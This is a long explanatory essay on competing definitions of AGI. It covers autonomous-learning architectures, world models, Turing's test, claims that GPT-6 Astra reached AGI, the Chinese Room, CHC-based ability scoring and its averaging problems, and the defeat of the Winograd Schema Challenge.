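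Each system can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can predict an action's results, which lets System B plan instead of trying everything. Its prediction errors can also serve as a reward for exploring. System B can collect better data for System A by turning to look at something, or by moving an object to find out what depends on it.

System M controls which kind of learning happens when. It monitors simple signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty, low energy or another person's direct gaze, and uses them to connect and disconnect the other parts. It doesn't process images or movements itself.

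Suppose a household robot meets an unfamiliar door handle. It pushes the handle down out of habit, but nothing happens and its prediction error jumps. System M switches learning on. If someone nearby is opening a similar door, System M directs the robot's attention to them, and System A learns how the handle moves. System B then tries to produce the same movement with the robot's hand, which differs from the person's. Once the errors are small again, System M returns the robot to habit. While the robot is charging that night, System M cuts off the cameras and motors and replays the day's attempts from memory, much as animals seem to do in sleep.

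Dupoux and colleagues say that current systems lack three abilities found across the animal kingdom: choosing their own training data, switching flexibly between ways of learning, and sensing how well they are doing. They also say that deployed models learn "essentially nothing", which is fair if learning means changing the weights but too strong if it includes in-context learning. They know of research on systems that adapt during use, but regard this adaptation as minor variation on a rigid design compared with how a child learns a whole language.

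Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, makes a similar complaint. When a model adapts through prompts and fine-tuning, people still choose the prompts and the settings, so the human "has been moved, not removed". Kriuk also objects that a language model can't turn itself into a decision tree when one would suit the problem better. This objection seems less serious, since people can't do that either. They draw the tree on paper, and a model can write a program for one.

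So far the A/B/M architecture is only a blueprint, and its designers think fully autonomous learning across a broad range of tasks is probably decades away. Sutton guessed in his July talk that AGI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

### LeCun's case for world models

The world model that System A learns is the part of this plan closest to LeCun's own research programme. He argues that a robot needs to predict what its actions will do before it takes them. A body can move in hundreds of independent ways, and a robot that had to try out combinations of them would break long before it learned to clear a table. Text describes only a little of what the robot needs to know, because few people write down how a full cup behaves when someone tilts it. Sensory data such as video contains a great deal of this information, and nobody has to label it.

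A model that predicts every pixel of a street scene has to use some of its capacity to predict the flicker of individual leaves. V-JEPA, the video model that Dupoux and colleagues use as their example of LeCun's approach, instead predicts an abstract summary of the missing part of a video, which can leave out such details. They cite evidence that this gives a better grasp of physics and transfers quickly to robots. An architecture that LeCun proposed in 2022 adds planning. The system runs possible actions through its world model, gives each predicted outcome an "energy" that is lower the better the outcome fits the task, and looks for actions with low energy. A configurator sets the system up for each task.

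Watching video doesn't establish what an action would do, which is Pearl's problem from the previous section, so the world model also has to learn from the system's own actions. LeCun's case is strongest for robots. It is weaker for a system that works entirely in text and code, because it already gets some experience of its own when it runs a program and sees the result.

Sutton agrees about learning from experience and counts LeCun's company among those moving toward it. But he thinks it is a mistake to build world models as low-level physics simulators. 胡 reports that Sutton wants a model that can answer questions like "If I take this job, will I be happy?" He regards even three-dimensional space as a detail of our particular world, which an agent should discover for itself.

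### AGI as an artificial scientist

Bennett's definition of AGI combines several of these demands. He defines intelligence as adaptability, including how much data and energy a system needs to adapt, and counts a system as AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" has to prioritise, plan and carry out useful experiments. Bennett thinks this takes autonomy, motives, an ability to learn cause and effect, and a balance between exploring to gain knowledge and using it.

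Autonomous learning and causal reasoning are easy to justify as requirements on this definition, because scientists have to choose their own experiments and won't learn much from the results if they can't tell causes from coincidences. But the standard is very demanding. Most people have never run a controlled experiment, and a system could do nearly every paid job without being much of a scientist.

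Bennett expects AGI to combine several methods, and he doubts that making language models larger is the easiest route. He writes that models like GPT-4 struggle with novelty "and always will", because novel things by definition have few examples. The definition is fine, but the prediction already looks too confident, given how well GPT-6 Astra did on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games.

### Whether to compare pretraining with evolution

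All of these arguments compare machines with children, and some people think the comparison is unfair. Dupoux and colleagues themselves stress that no animal begins life with a randomly initialised network. Animals inherit a nervous system that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, along with a schedule for its development. An LLM begins with random weights, so these critics argue that its first stage of training has to replace both evolution and childhood learning. They think we should compare the enormous amount of text it needs with the experience of all our ancestors, not with that of one toddler.

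This is a good reply to the claim that LLMs can't be intelligent because they had to read so much. It is also awkward for Sutton, because the infants he takes as his model inherit a great deal.

However, evolution and pretraining pass on very different things. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte. GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up several hundred times as much space. Evolution drew on vastly more experience than any one person has, but it could pass on only a small part of it. It largely passed on a way of learning things like French and bookkeeping, rather than the knowledge itself. Pretraining puts that knowledge directly into the weights, though it also produces some ability to learn, since LLMs pick up new tasks from their context.

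Dupoux and colleagues would copy evolution more literally. In their proposal, an inner loop simulates a lifetime, during which Systems A and B learn under a fixed System M. An outer loop then scores the whole lifetime and adjusts the starting state of all three systems, as natural selection adjusts genes. The outer loop would produce the rules for how to learn, so the developers would design only the environments and the scoring. The difficulty is the amount of computation required, because each simulated lifetime gives the outer loop a single data point, and it might need millions of them.

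Chollet's measure addresses the objection differently, by counting whatever a system has before it starts a task as priors, whether it came from genes, a programmer or a trillion words of text. Both the LLM's head start and the child's are therefore taken into account. The useful comparison is then how much practice a trained model and an educated adult each need on a task that is new to both. Comparing pretraining with evolution also doesn't explain why a model's weights should stop changing at release, which in that comparison corresponds to birth, roughly when a child starts learning.

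## The view that broad performance is enough

Some people in the field care little how a system acquired its abilities. On their view, often called functional, a machine is generally intelligent if it does a wide enough range of things well enough, whatever goes on inside it. We usually judge one another this way. A firm hiring a Portuguese translator reads sample translations and perhaps offers a trial week, without asking how the translator's brain stores vocabulary.

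Someone who holds this view can still think that AGI requires common sense or causal reasoning in practice, because a system without them would fail at too many things. But the view rules out adding a further condition once the system has succeeded, such as that it must have learned the way a child does.

### Turing's game

The view goes back at least to Alan Turing's *Computing machinery and intelligence* (1950), which replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. Turing wrote that if the answer depended on how people normally use those words, we would have to settle it with an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. In his game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes.

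The game sets no conditions on how the machine works, but Turing suggested that it might be easier to build one like a child's mind and then educate it with rewards and punishments. Brockman says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that this part of the paper struck him when he was learning to program, because a machine that learns might solve problems that no programmer knows how to solve. Turing and Sutton both emphasize learning, but for Turing it was a way to build an intelligent machine, and conversation was still the test.

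### The 2023 argument that language models were already general

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig apply the functional view to the language models of 2023. They list five ways in which these models were general, including their ability to discuss any topic that people had written about online, perform many kinds of task, handle images and sometimes sound as well as text, and work in dozens of languages.

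The fifth way, which they call instructability, matters most to their argument. A user could describe a new task in the prompt and the model would attempt it. One of their examples is to define "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters ("give" and "take" would qualify) and then ask for some. Earlier programs could only do what their engineers had planned for. MYCIN, from the 1970s, only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments. In-context learning extended the range of tasks from those in the training data to any that someone could describe.

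Agüera y Arcas and Norvig knew that these models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. They compare the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Google DeepMind researchers, requires more than breadth. It uses "AGI" for a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, and the models of 2023 were nowhere near that.

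Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's distinction between two kinds of criticism has held up better than their verdict on 2023. A *prescriptive* critic thinks a system must be built in a certain way as well as pass the test. An *empirical* critic thinks a system built in the current way won't pass. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject prescriptive criticism because it makes a particular design part of the definition of general intelligence. They welcome empirical criticism, which a system can refute by passing a well-constructed test.

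If a system passes a test and we still don't think it is intelligent, proponents of the functional view say we should improve the test. This is reasonable because, as they point out, a person who passes a law exam can usually do many related things, while a model tuned to that exam may not be able to. But the functional view then has no definite content until someone names the tests, and a critic who keeps improving them never has to concede that a system is intelligent.

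*Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) placed the essay in a long tradition of breathless predictions, going back to Marvin Minsky, who apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision might take a summer to solve. That history is a reason to distrust forecasts, but it is less of an answer to this essay, which was mostly about what existing models could already do.

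Agüera y Arcas has since gone further. He suggested to Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it would make everything else possible. The phrase adapts a computer science term for problems whose solution would also solve a whole class of others. He argues that LLMs, unlike people, have no clean division between language and reasoning, and they can now call on other programs for tasks they do badly.

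Until recently, developers had to write a separate connector for each program they wanted a model to use, and many programs had no way to connect. A model that can read the screen and work the mouse and keyboard can in principle use any software that a person can, so Brockman told Stratechery that this ability is "almost this universal connector". OpenAI's demonstrations of Astra, which Fried describes, included formatting a legal contract and booking a tennis court. This is some support for the idea that language leads to everything else, but only for things that people do at a computer.

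### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

Brockman's announcement in September 2026 was less definite than the headlines. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there," but he left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified as AGI. He was even less definite in an interview with Stratechery before the release, when he said he thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

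Huang's post was shorter and no more precise. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. He had made a similar claim before, and Tom's Guide's *'I think we've achieved AGI'* reports that he then put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building a company like Nvidia at "zero percent". So by AGI he must have meant something less than matching whatever people can do together.

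Both men had commercial reasons to say that AGI was here. Huang sells AI chips, and Walsh suggested to Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Using the term also had fewer contractual consequences because, as Siegler notes, it no longer matters to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while also suggesting that it was more or less here. None of this makes the claims false, but it is a reason to judge them by the evidence rather than by who was convinced.

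A week after the release, the AGI Society, a scholarly society with its own conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper notes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. It therefore evaluates Astra against many of the tests people have proposed.

The direct evidence on Astra comes mostly from recent benchmarks. Besides ARC Prize's puzzle games, which ARC Prize itself says do not prove AGI, the AGI Society quotes these scores:

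| Benchmark | What it covers | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using ordinary desktop software | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Work by AI agents | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a computer's command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level exam questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automating work | 41.4% |

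For two of the older proposals, Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, the Society had only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from the machine's design.

Other proposed tests measure abilities that none of these benchmarks covers. The Coffee Test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The Robot Student Test requires enrolling at a university and earning a degree. AI researcher Nils Nilsson's Employment Test requires doing the jobs that people do for pay. The Society also includes ten tasks from Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and notes that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

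The comparison also includes a warning against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of these claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The company said that a stronger internal model had generated the proposed proof and that Astra's part was to formalise and verify it.

Missing results are a bigger problem for the functional view than for its rivals, because someone who judges only by performance has no evidence where nobody has measured it, while someone who defines AGI by its design can still examine the design. Astra's results are strong evidence that it is very capable across a wide range of computer work, but the claim that it can do most of what people do still relies partly on extrapolation.

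### Driving, housework and a year in one job

Earlier in 2026, Greg Brockman said in a Big Technology interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate about how far text models could go was over: "it is going to go to AGI". LeCun has for years argued against such claims by saying that AI systems can pass the bar exam, but no robot can clear a dinner table as a ten-year-old can, and no car can learn to drive in about twenty hours of practice, as a teenager can.

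Self-driving taxis now carry passengers, and the AGI Society lists Waymo's comparisons of its crash rates with human drivers' among the longer-standing tests of machine ability. But engineers built these systems specifically to drive, using far more than twenty hours of data. If a proof that another model found doesn't count as evidence of Astra's ability, Waymo's driving doesn't either.

People who hold the functional view can reply that physical skill is separate from general thought. Someone paralysed from the neck down can't make coffee but can still have general intelligence. Turing thought an advantage of his game was that it drew a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual abilities, since he did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* likewise treats physical ability as adding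 to a system's generality but not as a prerequisite for AGI.

This seems right, but the paralysed person could still tell a helper how to make coffee in a kitchen unfamiliar to both of them, and would notice that the milk was about to boil over. A fair test of a language model would therefore give it a camera and a willing human helper. If the coffee got made, the model would lack only motor control, but if the milk boiled over, it would lack some of the everyday understanding that LeCun is worried about, and not having a body wouldn't explain the failure. Anyone who relies on OpenAI's charter also can't use this reply, because the charter doesn't exclude physical work.

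Long jobs are harder to set aside, because many of them involve no physical skill. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 claim was about information tasks that people can pose and answer in language and that have measurable results. A year of bookkeeping isn't much like that, because nobody poses most of the tasks. Much of the job is noticing that something needs doing, and a mistake in March may go unnoticed until the accounts are due.

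Brockman thinks notes can meet much of the need for continuous learning. When Stratechery's interviewer suggested that real AGI might have to learn continuously, he replied that whether memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad is a detail, and that writing things down had gone "unreasonably far". He also said OpenAI had painstakingly written instructions to show its models how the company does things, and that some of these now make Astra perform worse because it finds better ways on its own.

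If performance is what counts, he is right that it doesn't matter where the memory is stored. But tests that last a few hours can't show whether the notes are good enough. Astra's scores look weaker on computer work than on mathematics, but this gap is hard to interpret because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and Astra also scored only 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions fit on paper.

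### Behaviour without understanding

An older objection is that a machine could perform as well as a person without understanding. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself in a room with an English rule book for manipulating Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so running the right program can't be enough for understanding.

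The most common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and so become the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. It is hard to know how much to trust this intuition, because no one could memorise a rule book that good.

The philosopher Ned Block described a simpler machine, which stores a list of every possible one-hour typed conversation in which the machine's side sounds sensible. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins exactly like the current one and copies the next line. It would pass Turing's test, but all the intelligence seems to belong to the people who made the list. Block uses this case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* to defend "psychologism", the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent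 depends on the kind of processing that produces it.

Nobody could build Block's machine. If an hour's conversation ran to 1,000 words, and only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, its list would contain 10^1000 conversations. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Any real machine has to work out most of its answers somehow, so good conversation is much better evidence of intelligence in a real machine than in Block's. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, goes further and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

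If Searle and Block are right anyway, understanding, or the right kind of processing, could be a requirement for AGI by definition, and no amount of performance would settle whether a machine had met it. But their arguments give no reason to expect machines to do less. By Block's definition, the two systems he compares behave identically in every situation that they meet or could have met. The student who memorised last year's Hungarian exam is different, because a week in Budapest would show that he didn't know the language. If a translation agency could rent Searle's room cheaply, it would need just as few translators whether or not anything in the room understood Chinese.

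Some complaints sound like Searle's but are predictions. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig quote Marcus as saying that language models "have no actual idea what they are saying or doing", but he usually supports this claim with examples of their mistakes. His criticism is therefore empirical and can be tested again on each new model.

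## The view that general intelligence is a full set of human abilities

People who judge a machine by its performance have never agreed on which tests to use. Humans are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts, so some researchers draw on psychology to list the abilities that make up human thinking and test machines on each one. A critic who thinks a model lacks common sense or memory can then point to the test it fails.

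The most detailed attempt is *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues. Its authors include Gary Marcus, the advocate of hybrid systems, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human intelligence behind the list.

### Where the list comes from

That theory is called Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, and it summarises about a century of intelligence testing. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Some tests are more closely related than others. For example, people with large vocabularies tend to know a lot of history, and people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads tend to be good at mazes. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to find clusters of closely related tests, and they take each cluster as a sign of an underlying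 ability.

CHC theory arranges these abilities in three layers, with a general factor called *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests now follow the theory, at least implicitly.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists one version of the set, with 16 broad abilities, some of which concern smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out such physical abilities because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors or muscles.

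### Ten abilities and ten points for each

Each of their ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI. They published these scores in October 2025:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
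| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Common sense is worth only two points, as part of general knowledge. One sample question is whether making a sandwich usually takes longer than baking a loaf of bread. To earn both points, a model has to score above 85% on a test of everyday physical knowledge and above 80% on one of everyday moral judgement, which GPT-4 had already done. Other parts of what people call common sense come under different abilities, such as judging whether a video is physically possible (visual processing) and working out what another person knows (reasoning).

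The list of abilities has no separate entry for causal reasoning. On-the-spot reasoning covers deduction, induction, planning, understanding other minds, and adaptation. GPT-5 scored zero on the adaptation test, in which a model must sort cards by an unstated rule, using only feedback on whether each choice was right, and notice when the rule changes.

Learning after release, listed as long-term memory storage, is worth ten points. A tester might teach the model a cipher, tell it a story or give it a phone number. The model then has to use or recall what it was given in a new session, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. *Continual Learning*, a blog post about the definition, points out that storing experiences is not the same as learning from them. For example, a bookkeeper could remember the date of every payment without ever working out which clients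 pay late.

In August 2026 the project page for *A Definition of AGI* still had scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still relied on these 2025 scores. The zero for adaptation, at least, is probably out of date, because Hendrycks and colleagues relate adaptation to ARC Prize's puzzle games, and GPT-6 Astra did well on those.

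### Comparing a machine with actual people

The definition's standard is a "well-educated adult", but a score of 100% requires more than that. Full marks for induction require scoring in the top tenth of people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of picking the shape that completes a pattern, and full marks in mathematics require multivariable calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, so most well-educated adults would fall short of AGI.

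Burnell and colleagues propose comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, giving both the same tasks, instructions and tools. A machine would get a profile showing what percentage of these adults it outperforms on each of ten faculties, with no fixed pass marks.

Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them. The list draws on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as on intelligence tests.

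The disputed abilities are easier to find in the detailed version of this list than in its headings. Common sense appears once as knowledge, under memory, and again under problem solving, and both entries include cause and effect. Learning has six kinds:

- forming concepts
- associating things that occur together
- learning from rewards and punishments
- learning by watching others
- learning a skill by practising it
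- learning language

According to a footnote, a robust system should also be able to keep what it learns over time. Choosing how to learn comes under metacognition, and setting goals comes under executive functions, so a system would need to do well in at least three faculties to count as an autonomous learner.

Nobody can fill in such a profile yet, and the ones in the paper are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues found that tests are most lacking for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In March 2026 Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five abilities.

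### The averaging problem

Once each ability has a score, someone has to decide what the scores add up to. Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth. The arithmetic mean, which *A Definition of AGI* uses, is 81%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, is 0%, and so is the minimum. The methods also respond very differently as the tenth ability improves:

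| Score on the tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 81% | 57% | 1% |
| 30% | 84% | 81% | 30% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With an arithmetic mean, high scores on some abilities can make up for a low score on any other. A geometric mean falls to zero if any ability scores zero, but a merely low score reduces it surprisingly little. Only the minimum makes each ability a strict requirement, because it reaches a given threshold exactly when every ability does.

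This matters little for the definition itself, because a system can average 100% only by getting full marks on every ability, which makes the arithmetic mean as strict as the minimum. It matters more when people use the average to measure progress or set a lower bar. A system averaging 95% could have half marks on one ability, and one averaging 90% could lack an ability altogether. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% but has no long-term memory storage, and say that it would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

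Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, nonetheless use a score above 95% as the threshold for their forecast. Adam Khoja also co-wrote the definition. Khoja and Hiscott write that a system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link", which is a reason to use the minimum score rather than an average.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. It uses the generalised mean, which for ten scores is

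((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p).

The generalized mean equals the arithmetic mean when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as p falls toward minus infinity. Fourati averages it over all p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%.

The argument for a stricter measure is that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, so a severe weakness limits the whole system. This is plausible, but the reported scores depend heavily on how the calculation treats a zero. GPT-5 scores zero on one ability, so its geometric mean should be 0%. Fourati reports 16% because the calculation replaces the zero with a tiny positive number, which works out at a millionth of full marks. If it were a hundredth, the geometric mean would be about 39%, and the 24% would rise too. Fourati also notes that 24%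 is closer than the arithmetic mean to GPT-5's results on a difficult set of ARC puzzles, but there is no reason to expect percentages on two unrelated scales to match.

Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. This reasoning judges a system by its weakest faculty, though they don't combine the faculties into a single number.

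However, few people would pass such a test. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If each pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, it would be about one in eleven. A deaf person who doesn't speak could lose all ten of the points that Hendrycks and colleagues assign to auditory processing. Using the lowest score as the total would then put their general intelligence at zero, which is absurd. Burnell and colleagues avoid part of this problem by allowing that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. But then some items on the list are strict requirements and others are not, and we can't determine which from a formula for combining the scores.

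### Whether a theory of human differences fits machines

CHC theory describes how test scores vary together across people. The post *Continual Learning* argues that the theory doesn't explain why scores vary this way, but that it is still the most useful summary of human abilities available.

Factor analysis works on differences between people, so it can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. Common sense comes close to being such an ability, if it means the knowledge that nearly all adults share. A theory built from these differences could therefore miss the things that critics say machines lack. Hendrycks and colleagues do give common sense two points, but CHC theory gives little reason to think that is the right amount.

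A test can also measure different abilities in people and machines. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they received the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images. Most people can see the shapes easily, so the test measures their reasoning, but for these models the image version was partly a test of vision. Hendrycks and colleagues deal with this by giving half the marks for induction to each version.

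Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined whether AI models have anything like *g* by collecting the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks and calculating how much of the variation a single underlying score could explain. For the 19 models with complete results on five of the benchmarks, it explained 90%, compared with 40–60% in people. On a set of four benchmarks, the figure fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 on, but that last group had only four models, so the fall may not be real. The high figures are also hard to interpret, because later models tend to be better at everything and many models learned from similar text. The study therefore provides little evidence that abilities are related to one another in machines as they are in people.

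Psychologists use short tests to predict many other things about a person. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that a score can describe how a model did on some questions, measure an ability, or predict what the model will do elsewhere, and that each use needs its own evidence. It cites a study by Jung and colleagues that ranked language models by their answers to psychological tests designed for people. The ranking did not match how the models behaved on related tasks, and for sexism and racism, models that ranked higher on the tests tended to rank lower on the tasks.

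Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They write that reasoning tests predict how people do on other tasks but may not do so for AI, so they give reasoning the same weight as every other ability. They borrow the list of abilities from CHC theory but use each test as a direct measure of one ability, so they don't have to assume that the correlations found in people also hold for AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out another advantage of the list, which is that psychologists drew it up before the argument about AGI began, so nobody can quietly drop the abilities that a favoured system lacks. But the choice of tests and weights for machines came later and doesn't have this protection.

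Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point. They expect some human abilities won't matter for machines, and say researchers still need to show how each faculty affects performance on real tasks. Until someone does, the lists work better as definitions of AGI than as evidence of what a system needs in practice.

### Tools that stand in for a missing ability

A model that recalls facts poorly can look them up, and one that can't store new memories can reread a long record of what has happened. Anyone who judges these models by their results may not notice that an ability is missing.

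Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Very long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload a model's attention, and don't work for tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience. A search engine can find facts in a database, but it can't replace a model's memory of its own dealings with a client. The memory tests therefore don't allow external tools such as internet search.

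Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a system with its built-in tools, but they see a drawback for tests of memory. If a system searches the internet for the date of a battle, the test measures its ability to search instead of its memory for history.

Testing a system without tools is a good way to find which part of it is weak, but it can't show that the weakness matters. The objections about cost and scale are predictions, and they would be wrong if inexpensive notes were enough for a year of bookkeeping. A test without tools could still give a system that relied on such notes zero for memory, and the ten points for memory would then be required only by the definition. The rules also leave unclear whether a notes file that comes with the product is an external tool or part of the system, so two testers could give the same product very different marks for memory while agreeing about everything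 it did.

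## Whether machines still lack common sense

*A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-4 full marks for common sense, but critics had some reason to be unimpressed. Programs had already passed a well-known test of common sense without convincing its designers that they had any.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made up of pairs of sentences like this:

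- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence "it" is the trophy, and in the second it is the suitcase. People see this at once, usually without noticing that "it" could have meant either. Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis used a pair about councillors and demonstrators much like Lenat's. A program is given one sentence from each pair, picked at random, and has to choose between two answers. Guessing scores 50%, and people score around 95%.

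Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern argued in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012) that this would take common sense. Changing one word reverses the answer, so a trick like choosing the noun nearest the pronoun gets exactly one sentence of each pair right. They also avoided pairs that a program could solve by association. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" wouldn't work, for example, because pills can't be pregnant. Without such clues, a program seemed to need to know that things don't fit when they are too big or their container is too small. Levesque and colleagues called the test "Google-proof", meaning that access to a lot of English text probably wouldn't help much.

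This turned out to be wrong. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that the best of six programs at the only competition, in 2016, scored 58% on a set of similar pronoun questions. In May 2019 a program reached 72.5% on the main set of schemas, and by November another had reached 90.1%. Both used language models trained on a large amount of text and then on pronoun questions. One simple way to use such a model, without giving it a rule about containers, is to replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and see which sentence the model rates as more probable.

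Some of the questions also had clues that the designers had missed. One describes a man who has sold his house, bought another nearby and will be "moving out of it" on Thursday. People write about moving out of an old house far more often than moving out of a new one, so a program can pick the right house just by counting phrases. Other researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences in the main set were easy to solve this way.

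*WinoGrande* (2019) was a much larger set of questions, with an automatic procedure for removing statistical clues. Crowd workers wrote about 44,000 sentences. According to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), a language model first turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and the procedure then trained many very simple classifiers on random portions of these lists. If more than 75% of the classifiers got a sentence right, it probably contained a clue that had nothing to do with understanding, and the procedure could throw it out. After many rounds, 12,282 sentences were left.

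The filter may also have removed sentences that were easy for good reasons. Kocijan and colleagues complain that many of the remaining sentences were flawed, and some had no twin with the opposite answer. In any case, the filter only delayed programs' progress on the test. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), a reworded version of the test, people scored 94% on WinoGrande, the best early program scored 79.1%, and GPT-4 later scored 87.5%.

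### Two readings of a beaten test

When a program passes a test of common sense, either it has acquired some common sense or the test did not require any. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that their own challenge did not require any. People may use what they know about trophies and suitcases to work out what "it" means, but the researchers thought it was a mistake to assume that a program must do the same.

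In February 2011, before any machine had passed the test, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no progress on understanding. Critics often raise this kind of objection only after a machine has passed, so his looks less like an excuse. The test was also narrow, with fewer than 300 sentences and only one schema that involved reasoning about what other people believe.

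But the two readings aren't exclusive. A program might learn enough about sizes and containers to handle sentences, and still be unable to use that knowledge for anything else. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the facts behind the trophy sentence are the same ones a person uses to load a container or to follow a video of someone packing. This suggests how to tell the readings apart. If a system has really acquired the ability, it should:

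- do well on fresh questions that it can't have seen in training
- keep doing well when someone changes the wording slightly
- make mistakes like those people make, and not fail in strange places
- be able to act on what it knows as well as answer questions about it

The programs that beat the Winograd challenge did badly by some of these standards. Kocijan and colleagues cite experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who tightened the scoring and corrected for leftover clues and for answers that might have leaked from the training data. Scores dropped significantly. However, the experiments tested models trained specifically on pronoun questions, so they are weak evidence about today's models.

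### Written trick questions

SimpleBench is a set of written trick questions about everyday situations. Its makers keep most of the questions private, so it is a reasonable test of how models do on questions they haven't seen. In 2024 Freethink reported that the models of the time didn't reliably realise that things fall off a plate when nothing holds them there, had little sense of how long things take, and misjudged how people would behave in ordinary social situations.

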